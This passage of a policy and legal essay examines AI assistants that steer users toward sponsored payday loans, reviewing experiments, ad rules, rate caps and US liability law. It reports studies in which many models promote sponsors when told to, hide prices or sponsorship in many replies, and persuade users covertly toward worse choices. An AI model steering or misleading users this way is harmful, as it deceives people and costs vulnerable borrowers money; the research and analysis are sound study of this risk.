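Supporters of restraint would rather rely on competition between assistants. Sayyed points out that many AI services are cheap, and that people use them repeatedly and can compare them side by side. In its 1983 statement, the FTC recognised that companies have less reason to deceive people in such markets. An assistant with a reputation for pushing bad loans might lose users to competitors.

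This works well when people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Someone who asks for a recipe can judge it the same evening, but the renter may never learn that a credit union would have charged far less, so the app's reputation does not suffer. Sayyed concedes that users will find some answers harder to evaluate than others. Journalists and rival companies could run the comparison for everyone. That would help with a general assistant that millions of people use, but they are less likely to test a small budgeting app.

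Voluntary ad rules can do more, and the obvious model is Google's. Since July 2016, Google has refused ads for personal loans due within 60 days and, in the United States, also those with an APR of 36% or more. The rule applies to lead generators as well as lenders. Both limits would rule out ads for the renter's payday loan. OpenAI's ad policy sets no limit on a loan's price or length.

A company can apply a limit like Google's without deciding what counts as manipulation or whether the user was in distress. But the limit is crude and might also block an ad for the renter's credit-union loan. It does not cover revolving credit lines, which can be just as expensive. More importantly, it applies to ads, so it would not cover a sponsor's name that an operator wrote into the system prompt. A company that adopts a rule voluntarily can also loosen it, as OpenAI did with some of its ad rules in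 2026.

Users could also protect themselves by asking for a neutral comparison, which is free. Researchers have tested whether asking for a plain table of options weakens a sponsor's influence. But the users who most need the comparison may be the least likely to ask for it effectively. In de Silva's study, people with low financial literacy gave the models less information about themselves, and following the resulting advice left their simulated counterparts nearly $50,000 poorer by age 60. An operator could solve this by providing the comparison by default, which some advocates of stricter rules want the law to require.

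Even a good cost comparison has only a modest effect on borrowing. In *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing* (2011), Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse had a payday lender give some customers their cash in envelopes that showed how its fees would add up over three months, next to the cost of the same debt on a credit card. Those customers borrowed about 11% less afterwards. Many of them could not have used a credit card instead, so a comparison with a loan they could get might have a larger effect.

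### Capping the price instead

People who object to officials judging a chatbot's answers can support regulating the loan instead. About 20 states effectively cap small loans at around 36% or ban payday lending, and a federal law sets a 36% limit for military families. As in Europe, a cap limits how much a bad recommendation can cost the borrower, whether or not a sponsor paid for it. At 36% with no other fees, borrowing $500 for six months would cost the renter about $54 in interest, slightly less than the credit union's total charge.

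Many supporters of restraint oppose interest rate caps even more strongly than they oppose lawsuits over advice. Their best evidence comes from Illinois, which introduced a 36% cap in 2021. J. Brandon Bolen, Gregory Elliehausen and Thomas Miller, in *Credit for Me but Not for Thee* (2023), found that the number of loans to borrowers with poor credit fell by 38% and their average size rose by 35%. A lender can cover its costs at 36% on a loan of several thousand dollars, but not on $500 for two weeks. Some people therefore got no loan, and others may have borrowed more than they needed.

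Borrowers who lose access to one kind of expensive loan may turn to another. In *Consumer Borrowing after Payday Loan Bans* (2016), Neil Bhutta, Jacob Goldin and Tatiana Homonoff compared states with different laws and found that people moved to pawnshops and other high-interest credit, not to credit cards. A cap that covered every kind of loan would limit this, but borrowers might pay overdraft fees instead.

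A cap on the cost of credit protects a renter who could have joined a credit union, but it may take away the only lender willing to help a renter who could not. A rule on paid recommendations by AI assistants leaves payday loans available to both and protects only the renter with a better choice. Under that rule, lawful lenders lose only customers who would have preferred another loan. This should appeal to economists who worry about access to credit, although enforcing the rule requires a regulator to investigate what assistants tell people, while checking a loan against a cap takes only simple arithmetic.

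The CFPB could not impose a general cap on interest rates even under different leaders, because the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act denies it the power to set one. Congress or the states would have to do it.

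## Do assistants favour paying lenders, and do users follow?

A rule on paid recommendations is worth enforcing only if payment changes assistants' recommendations and people act on them. Researchers have mostly studied these two effects separately, using flights, books and investment funds. Two teams have tested whether assistants promote payday lenders, but both used simulated users, so the tests involved no real borrowing.

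### The dearer flight to Mumbai

Wu and colleagues tested 23 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, as assistants on a flight-booking website. The system prompt contained a mild instruction to favour three sponsoring airlines, such as "Try to guide customers towards purchasing flights from our sponsoring partners". A simulated customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai that day, and the model had to suggest either a sponsored flight at $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one at $500 to $699. The researchers chose the sponsors at random for every trial, so bias towards a particular airline could not explain the results. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

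Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. In some trials the researchers also told the model that the website would earn a commission of 1%, 10% or 20%, but the size of the commission had little consistent effect. A request to favour the sponsor was enough to influence recommendations, so an investigator might find no mention of a lender's fee in the system prompt of a budgeting app that steers people toward that lender.

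In another test, the customer had already asked to book the unsponsored flight. Every model brought up the sponsored one at least some of the time. The researchers found no false statements about either flight's price, duration or stopovers. But when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they concealed its price in 21% of replies on average and failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65%. The system prompt contained no instruction to hide this information. The FTC could call such replies deceptive even without a false statement.

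Wu and colleagues added a line to the system prompt telling the models to act only in the customer's best interests. Many then recommended the sponsored flight less often, though few stopped altogether. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often, often more than 90% of the time. The prompt still asked the models to favour sponsors, and they handled the conflict between the two instructions differently. An operator would need to test its own assistant to know whether such a line worked.

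### Richer customers got the worse deal

The models recommended the expensive sponsored flight to richer customers 64.1% of the time, compared with 48.6% for poorer ones. This complicates the claim that assistants single out the poor. If a sponsored assistant recommends loans in the same way, it is also harder to argue under the EU's AI Act that it exploits people's economic situation.

The pattern had exceptions. Three of the weaker models recommended the sponsored flight slightly more often to poorer customers. When customers had already chosen the cheaper flight and Llama 4 Maverick was prompted to write out its reasoning before replying, it brought up the sponsored flight with 53% of poorer customers and 31% of richer ones. Qwen-3 Next did so with 55% and 31%.

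The customers also differed in more than wealth. The richer ones were people such as neurosurgeons and law firm attorneys, and most wanted to go to Mumbai for pleasure. The poorer ones had jobs in places such as warehouses or fast food restaurants, and they faced an urgent problem involving family, work or housing. A model might have avoided recommending the more expensive flight to them because of the emergency, whatever their income.

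*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), a replication using GPT-3.5 Turbo, gives a better idea of the effect of customers' wealth because it varied only their stated wealth and the commission. The model recommended the sponsored flight to 10–15% of customers who had $500, about 70% of those with $5,000 and about 90% of those with $200,000. Most of the increase came between $500, which was too little to buy the sponsored flight, and $5,000, which was enough. The model seems to have recommended the flight to fewer poor customers largely because they could not afford it.

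That protection may not carry over to loans. A payday loan costs the renter nothing on the day they take it out, so a model that checks only whether the user can pay now would not rule it out. Consistent with this, Wu and colleagues found that models recommended the sponsored flight 21.4% of the time when customers could afford only the cheaper one. The rate rose to 31.5% when customers could afford neither, although buying the ticket would have put them in debt.

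### Payday lenders for someone short of rent

Wu and colleagues tested ten of the models on payday loans. In the system prompt, they asked the model to promote two real lenders, Advance America and SpeedyCash, "when you believe it is necessary for the user's benefit". The simulated user then described a money problem and asked what to do. In one of the five problems, the renter's, the user was a few hundred dollars short with rent due in a few days. The others involved a school laptop, a car repair, insulin for a younger brother and gambling losses.

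Every model except Claude 4.5 Opus promoted the lenders in at least 60% of trials, and some did so every time, while Claude did so in 0–1%. Claude did recommend sponsored flights in some trials, so a model can recommend some sponsored products while almost never promoting a harmful one.

The replication produced even higher rates. Maier and colleagues collected 100 replies from each of 12 models. The ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, promoted a payday lender in 958 of 1,000 replies. The other two, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, did so in all 200 of theirs.

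These totals depend on a crude scoring method. A program counted a reply as promotion if it contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so it would also count a reply that said "avoid payday loans". The researchers read 30 replies and estimated that such errors inflated the count by less than 2%. Thirty replies are too few to establish that, since finding no errors among them would still be consistent with an error rate of nearly 10%. Even at that rate, most of the replies would still promote a lender.

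More importantly, neither team reported testing the same questions without a sponsor. Some models might have mentioned payday loans anyway, so the results do not show how much the sponsor's instruction increased those mentions. The teams also did not report whether replies mentioned cheaper options, so a reply that suggested trying the landlord, a charity and a credit union before naming Advance America would count the same as one that named only Advance America.

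The wording of the instruction may also have raised the rates. In a parallel test, Wu and colleagues asked the models to promote paid study services if the user needed them, the same condition they had set for the lender. The GPT models solved the user's maths problem and never mentioned a service. They can do maths but cannot give anyone $500, so a lender may have counted as necessary under the instruction. The two experiments show that most of the tested models will promote a payday lender to someone in the renter's position if an operator asks them to, but not that they will pass over a better loan to do so.

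### What assistants recommend when nobody pays

For *Can you rely on AI for money advice?* (2024), the Australian consumer group CHOICE put money questions to three assistants that had no sponsor to promote. When it asked whether payday loans were good, Google's Gemini and Meta AI warned against them because of the high interest and the risk of a debt trap. ChatGPT listed pros and cons, and the pros included quick cash and no credit checks. Ally Stuart, a financial counsellor, told CHOICE it was "fundamentally dangerous" to present such loans in a supposedly balanced way to people in hardship.

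The contrast with the sponsored tests is suggestive, but CHOICE used older models and asked directly about payday loans, while the users in Wu and colleagues' tests only asked for help. The replication's scoring program would also have counted the warnings from Gemini and Meta AI as promotion if the warnings contained the words "payday loan".

An assistant with no sponsor has no commercial reason to hide the credit union. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) makes this argument about shopping in general, and recommends that companies wanting a sales agent build a separate one and disclose its role. But unsponsored advice can still cost people money. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) describes a gig worker who earned $18,000 a year and owed $3,500 on credit cards at more than 20% interest. A model suggested putting spare cash into savings products that paid about 4%. Each $1,000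 put into savings instead of toward the debt would cost the worker at least $160 a year.

### Asking for a table

Maier and colleagues also tested whether customers could avoid sponsored flights by adding one short request to their message. The most effective request was to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. It cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% across the ten open-weight models and from 53% to zero for the two OpenAI models.

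Other requests worked less well. The open-weight models still chose sponsored options in 3.7% of their recommendations when told to ignore any instruction to favour sponsors, and in 20.1% when asked to act as an independent travel adviser.

The result supports an operator's defence that users could have asked a better question, but these assistants already had details of the cheaper flight. A renter who asks for a table of loans will benefit only if the assistant has details of a cheaper lender and includes it.

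Nobody has tested the table request on loans. Maier and colleagues doubt that it would help, because people in financial distress can't easily shop around. They conclude that the only control left is safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. That conclusion is too strong, because an operator could provide the comparison by default.

### Choosing the worse fund

An assistant's promotion does no harm if people ignore it. The best evidence on financial choices comes from *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026). In their online experiment, 2,300 people decided how much of 100 units of experimental money to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index. One fund charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while the other charged 6 units per purchase and 3%.

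If someone invests all 100 units, fees leave (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.18 units in the first fund and (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.18 in the second, before any growth. Growth multiplies both amounts equally, so the second fund is better whatever the market does. For anyone investing 66 units or less, the first fund is also better whatever the market does. Everyone therefore had a better choice regardless of their attitude to risk, and economists would call the other fund "dominated".

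Some participants could ask a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to promote a randomly chosen fund. Others consulted a person who earned a commission if the participant chose a particular fund.

| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no interest disclosed | 87.2% | 34.4% |
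| Chatbot, bank's interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary person on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional adviser on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without any advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. The chatbot could therefore do a lot of good or harm, depending on its instructions. It was more persuasive than ordinary people, but when it promoted the worse fund, its lead over professional advisers was not statistically significant. The professional group had only 200 investors.

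The chatbot also misled people who would probably have chosen well on their own. Among participants who invested 67 units or more, 87.7% picked the better fund without advice, but only about 48% did so when the chatbot promoted the worse one. This group had higher financial literacy on average, so education alone may not protect people from a persuasive assistant.

The stakes were tiny, though. At the experiment's average returns, choosing the worse fund cost about 6 pence for someone who invested everything, and no more than about 9 pence at any level of investment. People may accept advice more readily when so little depends on it. The participants were also choosing an investment in a calm setting, whereas a borrower may urgently need money for rent.

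Human advisers have behaved similarly. In *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (2017), Santosh Anagol, Shawn Cole and Shayak Sarkar found that life insurance agents in India recommended unsuitable products that were strictly worse than others available. In an early experiment with AI, *Human Decision-Making Is Susceptible to AI-Driven Manipulation* (2025), Sahand Sabour and colleagues studied 233 people. In financial decisions, about 62% of those who talked to a manipulative assistant shifted toward harmful options, compared with about 36% of those who talked to a neutral one.

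### Sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested persuasion in a setting closer to ordinary shopping. They asked 2,012 frequent readers to choose an e-book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or an assistant. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Participants then said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books they thought the system had promoted. The last column below shows the average share of these guesses that were correct, counting people who noticed no bias as zero.

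| How the system promoted the books | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Assistant told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

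Putting sponsored books first made little difference, but active persuasion nearly tripled the rate at which participants chose them, compared with the search page. If loans work the same way, a regulator should worry more about what the budgeting app writes about a lender than about where the lender appears in a list. But the participants could see several books, while the app may show the renter only the top-ranked lender, and then ranking would matter much more.

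The assistants used five models, including Claude Opus 4.5, and the researchers found no significant differences in how persuasive the models were. A model that refuses to promote payday lenders may therefore still promote other products.

The experiment did not show that persuasion left people worse off. The sponsored books were selected at random, so they should have been about as good as the rest. When participants could swap their book for $1, those who had faced persuasion kept it about as often as everyone else. Roughly two-thirds of all participants took the dollar, which suggests few cared much about the choice. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups.

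### What a warning has to reveal

These two experiments weaken the case for relying on disclosure. Greubel and colleagues told participants that another participant, playing the bank, would earn a bonus depending on their choice, but not which fund would trigger it or how large it was. This disclosure, which resembles an app's notice that it "may receive compensation from partners", had no measurable effect. Salvi and colleagues warned people in advance and labelled every promoted book, but the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant.

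Similar problems arose in research on human advisers. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more if the estimate was too high. When the advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more. The estimators did not discount the advice enough and earned less than they would have without the disclosure.

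The main contrary evidence comes from politics. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Support rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no notice, and by 13.1 points among those who saw a label saying the chatbot was AI, which almost everyone already knew. It rose by only 6.3 points in another group that also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would defend and the order to hide its aim.

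The most likely reason for the difference is that this notice told people exactly what the chatbot was trying to do to them. An equivalent notice in the budgeting app might read: "The company behind this app has told it to recommend SpeedyCash, which pays for each customer." Nobody has tested a notice like that on borrowers. It could work less well because people may stop reading a notice they see every day. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required participants to exchange at least two messages with the chatbot, so they could not tell how many would have left the conversation after reading the notice.

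### An assistant with nothing to sell

People do not automatically do what an assistant suggests. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, which had no instructions to push them either way. They planned to give £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 among those who talked to another person and £30.40 among those who talked to nobody. The differences were not statistically significant, although participants trusted the AI much more than the human advisers.

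This suggests that an assistant changes users' decisions mainly when someone has told it to, which supports the focus on paid recommendations. But the assistant endorsed the user's own plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. A renter who already plans to take out a payday loan might therefore get approval even from an assistant with no sponsor.

*Tailored to you* (2026) found that people who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with an AI later said in a survey that they had followed its advice. Such reports are weaker evidence than observed choices, because people may remember following advice that matched what they already planned to do.

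### The missing evidence on borrowers

The companies have since replaced most of the models in the sponsorship tests. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used a version of GPT-5.6, but they had it argue about policy, not promote loans. No retest of the payday-loan question on models from late 2026 had been found by early December. Newer models might refuse to promote payday lenders, as Claude 4.5 Opus did, or might promote them more persuasively.

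The test setting is also artificial. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) notes that most studies of AI shopping advice send questions written by researchers directly to a model, bypassing the apps people use. The sponsorship tests also put the promotion inside the answer, whereas the big public assistants keep ads separate from it. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) found no publicly documented system in which advertisers openly bid for a place in the text of a reply, though private arrangements could still exist.

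There is even less evidence about real users. *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses* (2026) notes that large records exist of how people respond to ordinary online ads, but researchers have none for ads embedded in AI answers. None of the experiments measured whether anyone took out a loan.

The high promotion rates don't measure how much harm steering causes. Suppose 1,000 renters ask the budgeting app for help, and the sponsor's instruction raises the number who see the lender's name from 200 to 700. If a tenth of those extra 500 renters borrow because of it, the instruction produces 50 more payday loans. If a quarter of those borrowers could have had a credit-union loan, steering has harmed about 12 people, each of whom loses $313 if they renew four times. The experiments give a rough idea of how often models name a sponsor, but they provide little evidence of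 how many renters would borrow as a result and none of how many had a cheaper loan available.

A field trial inside a finance app could supply the missing numbers. Researchers could randomly add protections to an app that already takes lenders' money, since deliberately giving renters worse advice would be unethical. One group would get the app's usual answer, another would get the same answer with a notice quoting the sponsor's instruction, and a third would get an answer showing the sponsor's loan beside the cheapest one they could get. The researchers would check everyone's eligibility for a credit-union loan in the same way. With users' consent, they would then track each user's borrowing and fees for six months, including loans from outside the app.

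If 10% of users normally took the sponsor's loan and the comparison cut that to 8%, the trial would need about 3,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Measuring the effect on people who qualified for a cheaper loan would require a larger trial, since they might be a small minority. An app with millions of users could recruit enough people fairly quickly, but its operator has little reason to volunteer for a study that might show its recommendations cost people money.

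## Who is answerable, and who can bring the case?

A case requires a company that the law holds answerable and somebody with the power and a reason to sue it, even when there is good evidence that an assistant cost renters money. The FTC Act and most state consumer laws apply to nearly every kind of business, but the 2010 act, which contains the federal ban on abusive practices, covers fewer companies.

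That act applies to "covered persons", which offer or provide consumer financial products or services, and "service providers", which supply covered persons with a material service. The claim that the app abused the renter's trust requires that the renter relied on a covered person, so a company that is only a service provider has an extra defence.

### From the lender to the model

The payday lender is a covered person because it extends credit, but it may not have done the steering. If it disclosed the 391% APR and only paid for a mention, an enforcer would have to show that it supplied a misleading script, or that it knowingly or recklessly gave substantial help to an app that was breaking the law. Lenders run by Native American tribes are also hard to sue. A state generally cannot sue a tribe for money, though it may be able to get a court order against the people who run the tribe's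 lending business.

A lead generator that collects the renter's application and sells it to a lender is probably "brokering" credit, which the act covers but does not define. It may also be a service provider, because the official commentary on the CFPB's payday rule, reproduced by BankersOnline, includes companies that arrange loans for other lenders in that category if they give those lenders a material service.

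The budgeting app could come under the act by brokering loans, giving financial advice or acting as the lender's service provider. The law firm Cooley sets out these three routes in *CFPB Warns Digital Marketers About 'Abusive' Steering Practices*. The case for brokering is good if the app fills in the application and earns a fee when the renter borrows, but weaker if it only names the lender and adds a link.

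The advice route is broader because it does not require payment from a lender. The definitions, as published by FindLaw, include advisory services "to consumers on individual financial matters". They exempt publishers whose recommendations "are not tailored to the individual needs of a particular consumer". A magazine article about payday loans is exempt, but an assistant's reply based on the renter's rent, payday and bank balance looks tailored.

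On that reading, OpenAI could be a covered person when ChatGPT answers the renter. OpenAI would reply that it sells a general tool, and that Congress was thinking of credit counsellors and debt-settlement firms, which the act gives as examples. No court has settled whether a general assistant provides financial advisory services. OpenAI would have more trouble using the act's exclusion for companies that only transmit data, because the exclusion doesn't cover companies that select or modify the content, and an assistant does both.

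A developer that only rents its model to the budgeting app is the hardest company to hold liable. Service providers include companies that help to design or operate a financial product, but not those that supply "a support service of a type provided to businesses generally". A model that the developer also rents to law firms and shoe shops fits that exception well. The developer would lose the exception if it helped the app tune its assistant to sell loans.

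### Selling space or selling the answer

Under another exception in the act, a company is not a service provider solely because it sells a lender "time or space for an advertisement". The exception covers, for example, a newspaper that prints a payday lender's ad.

It is less clear whether the exception covers the labelled ads below ChatGPT's answers, because OpenAI also uses the conversation to choose which ad to show. The CFPB read the exception narrowly in a 2022 interpretive rule, *Limited Applicability of Consumer Financial Protection Act's "Time or Space" Exception*. According to LexBlog, the rule addressed digital marketers that combine advertising space with the targeting and delivery of ads. The bureau withdrew the rule in May 2025 with its other guidance, so a court would have to start from the text of the act.

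The CFPB's reading was reasonable, since newspapers don't use subscribers' private letters to choose which ads to print. But Congress included "electronic media" in the exception in 2010, when websites already matched ads to their readers, so a judge could conclude that some targeting is part of what an online advertiser buys.

The exception is much less useful to a budgeting app when the model writes the sponsored sentence, because the app is then selling its own recommendation rather than advertising space beside it. The exception also only prevents a company from becoming a service provider, so it does not help an app that is already a covered person because it brokers loans or gives advice.

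A paid listing can also reach the answer through an outside tool, such as a price-comparison service that the assistant consults. In *Ads for Agents* (2026), Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues queried tools that use a common connection standard and found evidence of advertising on only 0.57% of 101,363 open servers. On about half of the 226 servers that returned ads, the operators had inserted the ads themselves, and only 9.3% of the ads were explicitly labeled as sponsored. Even when an ad is labeled, whether the user sees the label depends on the assistant's model.

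The study shows how two companies could blame each other, although it was not about loans. If a loan-comparison tool labels a lender as sponsored and the assistant drops the label, the assistant's operator is the better defendant. If the tool never supplied a label, the tool's owner is the better defendant, and the operator can say it did not know about the lender's payment.

### Whose words are they?

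An operator might also rely on Section 230, the defence Meta raised in the District of Columbia ad case. That defence covers only information that someone else provides, so for an assistant it would depend on whether the model's answer counts as someone else's.

In March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg issued two rulings on the same day about Facebook ads for share scams, and they show where a court might draw the line on Section 230 protection. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors alleged that Meta's AI tools had written some of the false text, and the judge refused to apply Section 230. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta had amplified ads that scammers wrote, and Section 230 defeated their claims. In *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), Goldman says one way to read *Bouck* is that Section 230 does not cover new material a model creates.

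By that reasoning, Section 230 would probably protect OpenAI from claims over the wording of a lender's own ad, but would probably not protect the budgeting app from claims over a sentence its model wrote. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter object that a generative tool is neutral because it works the same way whether or not the advertiser has an unlawful purpose. That is a fair argument for a company whose customers type in the prompts, but it does not apply to the budgeting app, whose operator wrote the instruction to promote the lender.

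An operator could also argue that a model only remixes what other people have written. Daily Journal's *Defamation by Chatbot* says this argument should fail if the false information did not exist before the chatbot produced it. A loan recommendation is a closer case, because the phrase "fast and simple" may well come from a payday lender's website. But no website had recommended that lender to this renter, with this income and deadline.

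The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court gave state enforcers some help in *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). Massachusetts accused Meta of designing Instagram to induce compulsive use by children and of misleading the public about its safety. The court held that Section 230 did not bar these claims because they concerned Meta's own conduct and statements. A state could describe the budgeting app's hidden promotion in the same way. The court assumed the allegations were true and considered only Section 230, so Massachusetts still has to prove its case.

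It let Meta appeal on that point before trial. In federal court, *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), an opinion by Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, dismissed similar early appeals. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Section 230 stories*, objects that Section 230's main value was ending bad cases quickly. A small operator might settle a weak claim because it cannot afford years of litigation. No appeals court has resolved whether Section 230 protects an assistant's own answers.

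### A right to hear the recommendation

Operators can also invoke the First Amendment. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) bases the argument on the public's right to receive information, which avoids the question of whether a model is a speaker. The renter has an interest in hearing about every source of $500, including expensive ones.

The main ruling so far on whether a chatbot's output is speech is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's death after he used a companion chatbot. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, but she let the company assert its users' right to receive it, as Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* explains. The question remains open, and in October 2026 Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting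 Suit* reported a dispute over the same free-speech defence in Florida.

A ruling that assistants' answers are speech might not protect the budgeting app. The Supreme Court has long allowed governments to ban misleading commercial messages, and an answer that hides a lender's payment can be one. Governments can also require companies to disclose plain facts about what they sell, so a rule requiring the app to reveal the payment should be fairly safe from a free-speech challenge.

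A rule requiring the app to name a credit union would be easier to challenge, because the app would have to mention a rival's product. The defence is strongest for a truthful answer that nobody paid for, because that looks less like advertising and more like ordinary opinion. Even then, the digital rights group EFF accepts that governments can regulate chatbots if they tailor the rules to the harm.

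### Good intentions and small print

A deception claim does not require intent, so it is a weak defence for an operator to say that nobody at the company chose to mislead the renter. Meta argued similarly in *Bouck* that software, not a person, had reviewed the scam ads. Judge Seeborg replied that Meta had chosen to use the software and could not then claim "it had no idea what was going on". Goldman criticises the judge for passing too quickly over the question of when information in a company's systems counts as the company's knowledge.

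Intent still affects how much a company pays. Under the 2010 act, the maximum penalty was originally $5,000 a day for an ordinary violation, $25,000 for a reckless one and $1 million for a knowing one, and the limits have since risen with inflation. Complaints from users could therefore be valuable evidence of what a company knew. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), an activist said that Google's AI had falsely accused him of crimes. As a public figure, he has to prove that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. He had written to Google's legal department before the AI made the statements he sued over, and Judge Adams of the Delaware Superior Court counted this in his favour when she let the case proceed.

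The same case shows the limits of a disclaimer. Google relied on *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), in which a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim partly because ChatGPT had warned users about errors. Judge Adams noted that the Georgia court had evidence of what users saw, and that she did not yet have any.

The company behind a budgeting app would cite *Walters* if the app's terms said "AI can make mistakes" or "this is not financial advice". From the first warning, a renter would learn that the answer may be wrong, but not that a lender paid for it. The second is hard to reconcile with a service that asks about the renter's finances and then suggests a loan.

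Terms of service also give users fewer rights than they might expect. The *Bouck* plaintiffs argued that Meta had broken its own rules against scam ads, but the judge held that those rules imposed duties on users and did not require Meta to do anything. If a renter saw a loan ad after disclosing an eviction and sued OpenAI for breaking its ad policy, the claim would probably fail for the same reason. A regulator could still argue that OpenAI's public statements about the policy were deceptive.

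### What the FTC can recover

The FTC can ask a court to stop the budgeting app's conduct, but it may not be able to get the renter's money back. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the provision the agency had relied on for decades does not authorise refunds. The case concerned payday loans that Scott Tucker's companies had renewed automatically, adding charges each time. A lower court had ordered the companies to pay $1.27 billion.

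The FTC can still recover money if a company breaks certain laws or rules. ROSCA, the online subscription law, is one of them, which helps explain why it appears in so many cases against cash-advance apps. If the budgeting app is free, ROSCA does not apply, and the FTC would usually have to win an order in its own administrative process, then show in a second case that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Companies can still agree to pay in a settlement, but they have less reason to when the agency's alternative is slow.

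### States can ask for refunds

State attorneys general can enforce the ban on unfair, deceptive and abusive practices under Section 1042 of the 2010 act, and can seek refunds and penalties. They must normally notify the CFPB, which may join the case, but they do not need its permission. Hudson Cook's *Bipartisan Enforcement Is Rising in Consumer Finance* describes several recent cases, including one that Virginia filed in January 2026.

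The CFPB has tried to limit that power. Cooley's *Trump CFPB Asserts Narrower Role for State Enforcement of Federal Consumer Law* (2025) reports that, under the bureau's new interpretation, states may use Section 1042 to enforce the 2010 act but not other federal laws such as ECOA. A state could still allege that the app abused the renter's trust, but it should expect a legal challenge if it added a federal claim of race discrimination. Courts do not have to accept the bureau's interpretation.

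States also have their own statutes, which can avoid the dispute over who counts as a covered person. New York's FAIR Business Practices Act, which took effect in February 2026, added unfair and abusive practices to a law that previously banned only deceptive ones. The law applies to businesses generally, so the attorney general doesn't have to prove that the app brokers credit. Only the attorney general can enforce the new bans, but private citizens can still sue over deception. Some states have weaker laws, and some exempt lenders or other regulated companies. Covington's *Even as States Step Up, They Can't Fully Fill CFPB's Shoes* (2025) notes that states can act only where they have authority and jurisdiction.

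Many states are now willing to sue AI companies. Kentucky's case against Character.AI in early 2026 was the first by a state against an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states sued it on 14 October. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports another suit over harmful advice.

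The eight complaints mainly concern physical danger and children, but they also accuse OpenAI of falsely presenting ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists poor tax advice among the alleged harms. If a court accepts that theory for tax advice, a state could make much the same argument about loans.

### The renter's own lawsuit

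The renter cannot sue under the FTC Act, and courts have generally found no private right to sue over abusive practices under the 2010 act. Most state consumer laws do allow private suits. ECOA does too, and a borrower who proves discrimination can seek actual losses plus up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

Few lawyers would take an individual case over $313, so a class action would make more sense. In the earlier illustration, 12.5 borrowers were harmed for every 1,000 renters who asked for help. If a million renters asked and every harmed borrower renewed four times, the total loss would be about $3.9 million.

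Arbitration clauses often prevent such cases. Users who accept an app's terms may agree to take disputes to a private arbitrator, one person at a time. The Supreme Court upheld such clauses in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). The CFPB adopted a rule in 2017 to stop financial companies from using them to block class actions, but Congress overturned it before it took effect.

Arbitration clauses do not stop every case. In 2026 a federal judge refused to let Microsoft force ChatGPT users' claims into arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*, though that dispute concerned competition in cloud computing. The clauses also do not bind the FTC or the states, which never agreed to them.

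A private discrimination claim may also depend on how the renter describes the harm. The *Bouck* plaintiffs alleged that Meta targeted them with scam ads because of their race or national origin. Judge Seeborg held that California's civil rights law, the Unruh Act, did not cover this because nobody had excluded them from anything. A renter in California would do better to argue that the assistant withheld the credit-union loan than that it offered the payday loan.

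### When nobody paid

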